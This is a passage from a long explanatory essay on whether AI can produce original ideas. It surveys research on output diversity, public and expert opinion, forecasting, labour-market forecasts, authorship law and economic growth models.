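Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, is the simplest way to get more varied text. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' experiment, a higher temperature made GPT-4 repeat fewer words and raised its average score to 85.6, higher than the scores of 72% of people. But Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent effect across models, and a very high temperature produces nonsense.

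Min-p sampling is supposed to prevent nonsense by discarding any token much less likely than the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues tried it at twice their usual temperature, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. An earlier version of their paper concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, especially since the human evaluations in the min-p paper show no gain in variety.

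Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt, comparing the plain request for a metaphor with five other prompts on 12 topics. The most effective prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and it more than tripled one measure of how many directions the answers' embeddings varied in. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could easily be due to chance. More of the answers also became too obscure to classify. So a better prompt can make a model's most common idea less frequent, but most of the extra variety may be in the answers' wording rather than their ideas.

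Prompts can also make results worse. In *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, an earlier version of Shen and Uzzi's study, telling models to answer as a genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie lowered their scores on the word test. Repeatedly telling them to be more creative led them to give fake answers.

### Are scientific papers becoming more alike?

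If AI makes writing more uniform, the effect might already be visible in research papers. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) examined more than 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025 in eight fields, including chemistry, psychology and machine learning. They compared 300 papers per field and year with a fixed number, 3,000, from the previous five years. Without a fixed number, a growing literature would offer more chances to find a match.

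A program searched papers for pairs of passages with very similar embeddings and several important words in common. It excluded pairs that shared five consecutive words, in order to find similar content in different wording rather than copied sentences. From 2015 to 2020, about 0.43% of a paper's text matched an earlier paper. By 2025 the figure had roughly tripled to 1.34%, and a quarter of papers contained at least one match. Only about 5% of the matching pairs involved a citation. In a second database, the share of matching text also rose, roughly doubling.

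Doron-Arad and Mossel then had a language model pick out the pairs that made essentially the same scientific point. It found 155 in the six years to 2020 and 459 in the next five years. This suggests that more than style has changed, but a passage that repeats a known point may belong to a paper whose main result is new. The researchers say they measured how distinctive the text is, not how original the ideas are.

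They consider AI a plausible contributor, because the largest increase came as scientists took up AI writing tools. But the increase began in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Researchers in a field may also have been converging on the same phrases and topics for other reasons. Separating these causes would require knowing which scientists had used AI for their papers.

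## Who believes AI cannot originate, and why

About half of American adults put little or no trust in AI to create original ideas, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026). Few other polls come as close to measuring whether people believe AI can originate. Most cover how chatbots work or how AI will affect people's own creativity, and the answers are easily mistaken for support for the remix claim.

### What surveys have asked the public

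YouGov polled 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. When it asked how much they trusted AI to "create original ideas", 11% said a great deal, 27% a fair amount, 24% not much and 28% not at all, while the rest weren't sure.

The 52% who answered "not much" or "not at all" don't necessarily think AI can't be original. Some may think it has original ideas too rarely to be relied on, and others may distrust AI in general. That distrust probably explains part of the result, since even fewer people trusted AI to make unbiased decisions (32%) or ethical ones (23%).

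YouGov also asked how AI compares with people who do various things professionally, both now and a decade from now.

| Task | AI is better now | About equal now | AI is worse now | AI will be worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing novels | 13% | 20% | 51% | 45% |
| Composing music | 14% | 16% | 46% | 42% |
| Creating visual art | 22% | 19% | 43% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 17% | 39% | 33% |
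| Driving cars | 14% | 16% | 54% | 41% |
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 20% |

People expected AI to improve only slightly in the arts over ten years, and not at all in translation. Many of them may therefore expect AI not to change much at anything, rather than believe that its creativity in particular is permanently limited.

In the same poll, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Since this and the 52% who doubted AI's originality add up to 116%, at least 16% must have held both views. Those people did not take AI's lack of original ideas as a reason to expect little effect on employment.

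The Pew Research Center's questions about creativity are about people, not AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that in June 2025, about half of Americans said AI would erode people's ability to think creatively. Someone could give that answer whether or not they thought AI was creative.

The best evidence on how people think chatbots work comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the full dataset. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, people chose as follows:

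| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses what words should come next, using patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Two thirds of Americans (66%) chose the first or third answer, both of which imply that the chatbot's reply exists before anyone asks for it and is therefore a copy. The remix claim, by contrast, is about what AI is capable of and doesn't depend on a mistake about how it works. Someone who correctly chose "guesses what words should come next" could easily hold the remix claim, since Bender and colleagues describe a stochastic parrot in much the same way. And someone who chose the database might have been thinking of chatbots that search the web. The 45% is therefore not an estimate, a minimum or a maximum for the share of people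 who hold the remix claim.

Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose the right answer. One reason may be that people mostly use chatbots to look things up. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question and 29% to generate creative ideas.

A third of the people in the Searchlight survey also thought that programmers had written rules for how the chatbot should write. Lovelace's engine would have worked roughly that way, and someone who believes chatbots do too has a good reason to think they can't originate anything.

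People who think of a chatbot as a store of existing text may trust it more for that reason. Mishra worries that they will assume its answers are verified facts. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports interviews with weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Many Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral collectors of other people's information, and considered this a strength.

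### The same work under different labels

People who call a piece of AI writing unoriginal may be reacting to the writing or to the fact that an AI wrote it. Researchers can separate the two by showing everyone the same work and changing only the stated author.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. In one experiment, described in the researchers' *Online Appendix*, 1,572 people read short stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers who thought an AI had written the story found it less appealing by 0.39 points. The penalty was also 0.39 points among readers who thought a person had written it with AI's help.

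Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that naming a human or an AI as the author had no reliable effect on ratings of a story's creativity, originality or enjoyment, but they acknowledge that their study was too small to detect an effect of the size Raj and his colleagues found. They showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name and 4.52 with Claude's. That gap of 0.20 is about the same as in Raj and his colleagues' experiment with 2,753 people, where the AI label lowered ratings by 0.20 to 0.24 points. But with about 80 people per group, and given how much the ratings varied, chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 0.22. The study does suggest that the effect on short fiction isn't large.

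*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of dozens of experiments. Labeling a picture as AI-made had a small effect on how much people liked it and a moderate effect on how they interpreted it, including how creative and profound they found it. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effects were weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online.

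Researchers disagree about why people mark down art they think AI made. In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues found a larger penalty among people who believe that only humans can be creative. They argue that AI art threatens this belief and that people defend it by marking the art down. A simpler explanation is that people with this belief will give a low creativity score to any picture they think a machine made, whether or not they feel threatened. In two experiments, Raj and his colleagues found that how threatened people felt didn't explain the penalty.

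How authentic people found the writing did explain it statistically. This isn't very informative, because calling a story inauthentic may just be another way of saying that it matters who wrote it. Effort is a more specific possible explanation. Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write if they thought a person had written it, and six minutes if they thought Claude had. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. *Humans versus AI* describes an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people became less prejudiced against machine-made art after watching videos of robots physically making it.

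Doubts about AI's abilities seem to matter less. In Raj and his colleagues' experiments, telling people about AI's cognitive or emotional capabilities before they read a story didn't reduce the penalty. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) also found that people devalued art labeled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work. Both results fit the authorship reading, in which people object to who made the work rather than to the work itself.

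*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it. If this is because they assume that anything good must be made by a human, people who believe AI can't create good art will seldom notice evidence against their belief. But the study measured both judgments without manipulating either, so it can't show whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or the reverse.

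A penalty of about 6% is also much too small to explain why someone would deny that AI can originate anything. It is a better reason to hide the author's identity in studies of originality, as Si and colleagues did when they compared research ideas.

### What experts doubt

In the best-known survey of researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, although the title of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models. This survey didn't ask about originality either.

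According to The Decoder, the report lists several weaknesses in current systems. They plan badly over long periods, can't keep learning after training, lack a structured memory of past events and reason poorly about causes. A system with all these weaknesses would fall well short of AGI but might still have a new idea. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, comes closer to the remix claim in IBM's *Beyond big models*, where she says models need to "truly understand, not just predict".

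A later poll of about 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, provides only indirect evidence. The experts split almost evenly over whether a few organisations would still control the most advanced AI in 2035. The Council thinks this probably reflects a disagreement about whether progress will keep coming from larger models or from new methods, but it didn't ask the experts about this directly.

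Individual experts' reasons are more useful than these totals, because the results from 2026 are relevant to only some of those reasons.

**Yann LeCun**, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He usually argues that models learn too little about the physical world from text. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind since, and the mathematical results give him little reason to, because a model can prove theorems without that knowledge.

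The psychologist **Gary Marcus** has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to repeat binary numbers, using only even ones. It couldn't repeat odd numbers, because none of its training examples ended in 1. His argument is the boundary reading, and the new proofs count against it unless "beyond the training data" now means something narrower than it used to. Marcus also argues that neural networks need help from programs that follow explicit rules. A supporter could cite Lean, the rule-following program that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Lean only checks proofs that somebody or something else has thought of. The unit distance proof also came from a general-purpose model.

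In a 2023 newspaper essay, **Noam Chomsky** and two co-authors argued that language models describe and predict but don't explain. They also objected that such models could learn languages no human could. Chomsky had a severe stroke a few months later, so the essay is best read as a judgment of the models of that time. The evidence from mathematics on whether models can explain is mixed. Specialists could follow the unit distance proof and learned something from it, but nobody can yet tell from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis why the hypothesis is true.

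Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the argument that has held up best. In an essay from early 2025, he recalled being an excellent student who could predict exam questions, then finding that he was a mediocre researcher. He thinks AI models resemble the excellent student. A great scientist, he argued, asks questions that nobody else has thought of and is willing to contradict what everyone believes, as Copernicus did. His point about asking new questions still looks right, since people chose nearly all the questions that AI answered in 2026. His point about contradicting accepted beliefs looks weaker, because the model that settled the unit distance problem pursued an answer that most experts believed was wrong.

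Experts who work with AI tend to describe its contribution as breadth and speed. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve to match or slightly improve on the best known solutions to 59 of 67 mathematical problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he says that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, took a day or two.

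Mathematicians seem to be adopting AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before formal review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. A mathematician can also use AI every day and still believe that it never has an original idea.

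### Why forecasters underestimated AI

If doubts about AI's originality distort people's expectations, the effect should appear in their forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that AI later achieved on three tests.

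| Test | What it covers | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all three at

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \approx 0.0013,$$

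or about one in 740. The specialists' figures would put it at about one in 43. But the results weren't independent, because the same general progress in language models raised all three scores. It is fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress than three separate ones.

Doubts about originality are a poor explanation for that mistake. The superforecasters gave their lowest probability to MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge that is already in textbooks, and the remix claim gives no reason to expect a model to do badly on such a test. The forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT came out, so they may not have expected companies to spend so much on AI so soon.

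Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters did about as well as the specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Forecasters have also been right about AI and mathematics. In a survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The same forecasters' prediction for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. If they generally doubted AI's originality, their mathematics forecast should have been too low as well. However, they were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three years ahead.

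None of these tests requires a new idea, because people already know all the answers. The Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, are a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about them between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at about 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter at about 30%.

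AI did it within 15 months. The 60% forecast may still have been reasonable, since things with a 60% chance usually happen. But few people who expected a solution in 2026 would have put the chance of one by 2040 as low as 60%, so most of the panel probably expected it later. Doubts about originality could have played a part, but forecasters who gave low figures might instead have been thinking of the difficulty of the problems, which had defeated mathematicians for decades. To find out, researchers would need to compare the forecasts of people who did and didn't give such doubts as a reason.

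### Whether critics keep moving the standard

People impressed by AI often complain that whenever it does something supposedly impossible, critics decide that the task never required originality. In a well-known precedent, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. When specialised chess programs became that strong, he concluded that chess didn't require thought after all.

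Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable. He had guessed that chess required general intelligence, and programs that could do nothing but play chess showed that it didn't. Critics of AI can likewise say that each result teaches them more about what originality involves. "Originality" was a vague word to begin with. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* devotes much of its discussion to how psychologists and AI researchers define and measure creativity, and a definition may well need revision when someone first applies it to machines.

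The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that a good revision of a theory predicts something new that could turn out to be false, while a bad one only explains away the last failure. Gowers's suggestion about hints passes this test, because it predicts that AI will fail at proofs that need long hints. Buzzard's remark about 150-page proofs also passes, although it turned out to be wrong within four months. The claim that "it was only recombination" fails the test when someone repeats it after each new proof but won't specify what wouldn't count as recombination.

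Critics can also avoid the charge by setting the standard in advance. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, a researcher at Epoch AI wrote down what the results might show. Models from Google and OpenAI then solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this was weak evidence of progress, because the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder. By the same reasoning, a solution to the sixth would have been important evidence.

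The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because the objection that Alpöge guided Claude to the proof is not necessarily a new condition. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a forecasting website, already required the AI system to be "operating independently" and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Forecasters who accepted those terms in 2024 can apply them now without moving the standard, but someone who said in 2024 that AI could never contribute a crucial idea to such a proof, and now says that only unaided proofs count, has moved it.

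The charge is also often unfair because it treats many critics as one person. Chomsky wrote about explanation in 2023, Wolf about asking questions in 2025 and Buzzard about long proofs in 2026. Each man was stating his own view, though in order the three views look like a retreat. To show that a standard has moved, one has to find the same person applying two different standards.

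## How the belief enters labour policy

One of the best-known forecasts of automation treats originality as a trait that protects a job from machines. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They rated writers, artists and mathematicians among the safest. When they returned to the question ten years later, their reasoning had changed.

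### How originality became a number

Frey and Osborne's method had five steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that describes jobs, and chose nine traits that they thought would be hard to automate. Two concerned creativity: originality, meaning the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas, and knowledge of the fine arts. The others concerned social skills, dexterity and cramped workplaces.
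2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. A job got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the jobs they felt most sure about.
3. They trained a statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, on those 70 jobs. It calculates a score $f$ from the nine traits, and jobs with similar traits get similar scores.
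4. They turned each score into a probability of automation, $P = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$.
5. They applied the model to all 702 occupations, including the 70, so it could correct their labels. They had labelled surveyors as automatable, for example, but the model gave surveyors only a 38% chance.

The researchers did not label writers and authors, so the model's estimate for them depended entirely on how their traits compared with those of the labelled jobs. The model gave them a 3.8% probability of being automatable ($f \approx -3.2$) and ranked them 123rd safest. Fashion designers, whom the researchers had labelled as not automatable, got 2.1%. On a scale from 0 to 100, originality averaged 51 in the low-risk jobs and 32 in the high-risk ones, the largest gap for any of the nine traits.

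To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the rest. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the traits, but not that they were correct. If the labellers had been wrong to think that creative jobs were safe, the model would have learned their mistake and still passed the test.

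They didn't base this view on the remix claim, since they wrote that "generating novelty is not particularly difficult". Following Boden, they thought the main obstacle was getting computers to judge creative work, which required stating what people value clearly enough for a programmer to encode it.

Preference tuning has since let developers get around that obstacle, because they no longer have to define a good story themselves. The resulting models have rather average taste, but many customers are happy to pay for it.

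### What Frey and Osborne said later

The remix claim did appear in Frey and Osborne's reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, written in 2023 and published the next year, which described generative AI as "remixing and recombining" music or text. They thought it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's 1957 film. They argued that training a model on Impressionist paintings would never lead it to Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as art. They also asked what prompt Duchamp could have given, and what a system should optimise if the goal is something entirely new. This repeats their 2013 argument about values, and it is stronger for conceptual art than for mathematics, where a proof checker can recognise success.

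They concluded that, without major breakthroughs, the obstacles they had identified in 2013 would continue to limit automation. They also suspected that language models were already near their upper limit, but progress since then has proved this wrong.

Although Frey and Osborne accepted the remix claim, they predicted lower pay for many people in creative jobs. They expected AI to help average writers and designers undercut more skilled ones, much as satellite navigation helped new drivers compete with taxi drivers who knew every street. Earlier research by Frey and others found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered a city.

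Frey repeated the claim with more reservations on the SuperDataScience podcast in 2025. He said that language models "do recombination very well" but can't make certain leaps. He imagined someone in 1900 asking a language model whether people would ever fly. Its training data would include many failed attempts and no flying bird heavier than about 30 pounds, so Frey doubted that it could have produced the Wright brothers' design. He thought people were safe at the frontier of discovery "for now at least", but was willing to consider that this might change.

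In mathematics it changed within about a year. The flight example is harder to judge, because the Wrights also built and tested gliders, which no model could have done from text alone. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), Frey stressed a different weakness. Amateurs had beaten the best Go programs by leading them into positions the programs wouldn't have met in training. This supports the boundary reading, but it concerns a program's reliability in unfamiliar situations, not whether it can ever produce a good idea.

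### Scoring jobs by what models can do

Newer forecasts mostly don't ask whether a job needs originality. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task in a job, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Raters put each task in one of three groups:

- **Not exposed:** a language model wouldn't save that much time.
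- **Directly exposed:** a chatbot alone would.
- **Exposed with software:** a chatbot alone wouldn't, but additional software built on a language model would.

The main measure counts tasks in the last group as half:

$$\beta = \text{share directly exposed} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share exposed with software}.$$

Human raters judged every task of writers and authors to be exposed, either directly or indirectly, and their ratings gave the occupation a $\beta$ of 82.5%. This measure counts indirectly exposed tasks at half weight, so if $d$ is the share directly exposed, then $d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d) = 0.825$, and $d$ is 65%. The raters therefore thought a chatbot alone could halve the time for about two thirds of a writer's tasks.

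These are the five occupations with the highest $\beta$ in the human ratings, together with their probabilities from *The Future of Employment*:

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Exposure, $\beta$ (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
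| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 77.8% |

None of the five occupations was in the 2013 high-risk group, which started at a 70% probability of automation. Mathematicians had a probability of 4.7%, but ten years later GPT-4 classed all of their tasks as directly exposed.

The two columns measure different things, so only the rankings are comparable. The first is the chance that machines could do the whole job, and the second is roughly the share of tasks that would take at most half as long with AI. An editor who works twice as fast with AI may be busier than before. The ratings are also guesses by people who knew language models well but often didn't know the occupations, which may be why animal scientists rank so high.

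Later work has confirmed the reversal, though partly with the same kind of rating. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores job advertisements and lists "poets, lyricists and creative writers" as the most exposed occupation, at 0.839. Short-order cooks score 0.043. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) had language models break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps and sorted the steps by content. Planning and design was the most exposed kind of work, and physical work with tools was the least. These two were in the opposite order under the 2013 scores.

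Gao and Huang conclude that such rankings describe the technology of a period, not the work itself. Part of the reversal comes from a change in what researchers count as automation. We should be cautious about the new rankings too, since better robots could reverse them again.

### From forecasts to career advice

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* ends with the advice that, to win the race against technology, workers "will have to acquire creative and social skills". This advice depends on a claim about what machines can't do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly recommended teaching creativity and critical thinking partly because they are hard to automate, in its 2019 report *Fostering Students' Creativity and Critical Thinking*.

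Other policy documents recommend creativity because employers say they want it. For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers, who expected creative thinking to become more important by 2030. Creative thinking could become more important even if AI were very creative, since someone still has to decide what to make and judge the results. If employers don't need many original ideas, it might not become more important even if AI could never have one.

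The same employers who expected creative thinking to be in demand also expected the number of graphic designers to fall. Both can be true, because creative thinking is useful in many jobs, while graphic designers sell a product that clients can now partly generate with AI. A student who takes the forecast about creativity as a reason to become an illustrator has confused demand for the skill with demand for the occupation.

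Some advisers now start from exposure to AI instead. Steele and Cruz (2026) averaged five exposure models in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* to help students and career changers. They found that healthcare practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Frey and Osborne had also shifted their emphasis by 2023, writing that the ability to deal with people in person would become particularly valuable.

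### What has happened to creative work since 2023

Freelance markets provide some of the earliest evidence because clients there can stop hiring quickly. Steele and Cruz cite research by Demirci and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, freelance job postings for writing and programming fell by about 21% relative to postings for work that is harder to hand to a chatbot. They also found that postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out.

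Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, those in the most affected fields, such as copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than freelancers in other fields. A strong record didn't protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more. This counts against Frey and Osborne's expectation that AI would compete with average talent rather than the best, though a good record on Upwork doesn't measure originality.

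The decline in translators' work started well before chatbots. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions where people took up Google Translate at different rates. They found that translator employment grew more slowly where use of the tool rose faster, and estimated that this left the country with about 28,000 fewer translation jobs by 2023. Translators are usually hired to preserve someone else's ideas, so a machine can take their work without having original ideas.

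Evidence on illustration and music is weaker. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 members in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, and respondents can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. A much-quoted figure for music is a 2024 forecast that AI will put 24% of creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC, an international body for royalty-collecting societies, commissioned it from consultants.

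AI's effect is harder to isolate in the wider labour market. Steele and Cruz describe payroll research that found employment falling by up to 13% among younger workers in the most exposed occupations. But other researchers attribute the fall in entry-level hiring mainly to remote work, which makes junior staff harder to train. These explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do remotely are mostly the ones AI can do (a correlation of 0.7). The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives another reason not to blame chatbots for all the changes in those jobs. The freelance studies are less open to this objection because they compare similar workers just before and after a release.

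Together, these studies are good evidence that AI can take paid creative work without originating anything. Most clients who commission a product description, for example, want it to be accurate, readable and cheap. Premise 4 of the argument from remixing to small effects is therefore false for at least some creative jobs.

Whether a whole occupation shrinks depends on demand as well. Suppose AI doubles the amount a copywriter can produce in a day, and competition then halves the price. If $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price, they will buy $2^{\varepsilon}$ times as much copy. Each copywriter now produces twice as much, so the number of copywriters changes by a factor of

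$$\frac{2^{\varepsilon}}{2} = 2^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, about 29% of the jobs disappear. If it is 1.5, the number of jobs rises by 41%. Frey and Osborne suspected that demand for entertainment responds weakly to price, because people have limited time to watch or read. The formula doesn't include originality, which would matter only if customers insisted on it and AI couldn't supply it.

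### Who can count as an author or inventor

American law reserves authorship and invention for people, which may look like official support for the remix claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

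The appeals court based its decision on the wording of the Copyright Act, not on whether the picture was original. The Act normally sets the length of copyright at the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and it mentions an author's nationality, signature, and surviving spouse and children. From these provisions, the judges concluded that Congress meant human authors. They left any change to Congress. An AI system could produce a work as original as *Fountain* and still fail this test.

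Claiming copyright in something made with AI does raise a factual question about how much the person contributed. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. That is a claim about how current software works, and better tools could make it false. It doesn't address whether the AI was creative. Smit observes that the debate over protecting AI output depends on whether people see AI as a mere tool or as something more.

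Patent law works in a similar way. Thaler had also named an AI system as an inventor, and in 2022 an appeals court ruled that the word "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance comparing AI systems to laboratory equipment and other research tools. To count as an inventor, a person must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

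If an AI system alone came up with an invention, it seems there would be no inventor and so no valid patent. This problem would never come up if AI couldn't originate inventions. The rule behind this problem is a legal choice about who may own inventions, and it matters more as AI gets better at inventing.

In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters and actors were on strike together for the first time in over sixty years. Frey and Osborne describe this as a strike against generative AI, although pay from streaming was also a major issue. Under the writers' agreement that followed, nothing an AI produces counts as "literary material" or as source material. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

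The definition protects writers' pay. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for an original one. Without the rule, a studio could have generated a poor first draft, hired a writer to fix it and paid only for a rewrite. Writers who doubted that AI could write a good film could still worry about this if they expected a studio to find a bad draft useful in a negotiation.

### Judging mathematicians by what AI can't do

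Mathematicians have started to discuss a rule that would test the belief directly. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, argues that when we judge a paper as a human contribution, "every component that standard AI tools can reproduce should be subtracted", even if the author did the work by hand. The remainder might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or organising a theory.

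A referee could apply this rule by giving an AI system a paper's problem and seeing how much of the paper it produces. Unlike Frey and Osborne's labels, the rule doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which abilities only people have. Guo would apply the same standard to every paper instead of trying to detect who had used AI, since writing style is an unreliable clue.

The result would depend heavily on what the referee gives the system. Suppose a paper proves its main theorem through 20 smaller results. If the referee supplies the statements of all 20, an AI might prove every one, and the author would seem to have contributed little. But choosing those statements may have been the hard part, and the same AI might fail if given only the main theorem. Gowers's proposal to measure a proof by the length of the hints it requires would help, because the referee could record how many hints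 the AI needed.

The AI would also need a knowledge cutoff earlier than the paper, or it might reproduce the proof from its training data. Under Guo's rule, a mathematician who spent 2024 on a result that AI could reproduce by 2026 would lose credit for it, although the work was just as difficult and original when they did it. The rule measures how replaceable a contribution is now, which is reasonable for an employer to consider but a poor test of originality.

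Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, says that he and other mathematicians fear for their jobs, which were among the safest in the 2013 model. He says his profession has long given its highest rewards for solving famous old problems. Now that AI can solve some of them, he has noticed people arguing that the problems were only ever a means of developing theories, which AI isn't yet good at. He warns that "even that might soon change". If it does, a hiring committee that followed Guo's rule would have to stop giving credit for theories too.

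## How the belief enters investment and growth forecasts

Economists have reason to care whether AI can originate anything, since in most theories of growth, countries keep getting richer because people keep finding new ideas. AI that only does existing work more cheaply would raise output once, but AI that does research might raise it faster every year.

### From research effort to growth

An idea production function links the growth of technology to the amount of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this one:

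$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology and $\dot{A}$ is how much it rises per year, so the left side is technology's growth rate. $S$ is the number of researchers, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. If $\lambda$ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

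The paper sets $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4, and takes research effort to have grown by about 4% a year. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if $S^\lambda$ rises as fast as $A^\beta$, so that rate is $0.75/2.4 \times 4\% = 1.25\%$ a year. Starting from there, the formula gives these results:

| What AI does | Productivity gain after 10 years | After 50 years | Eventual growth rate |
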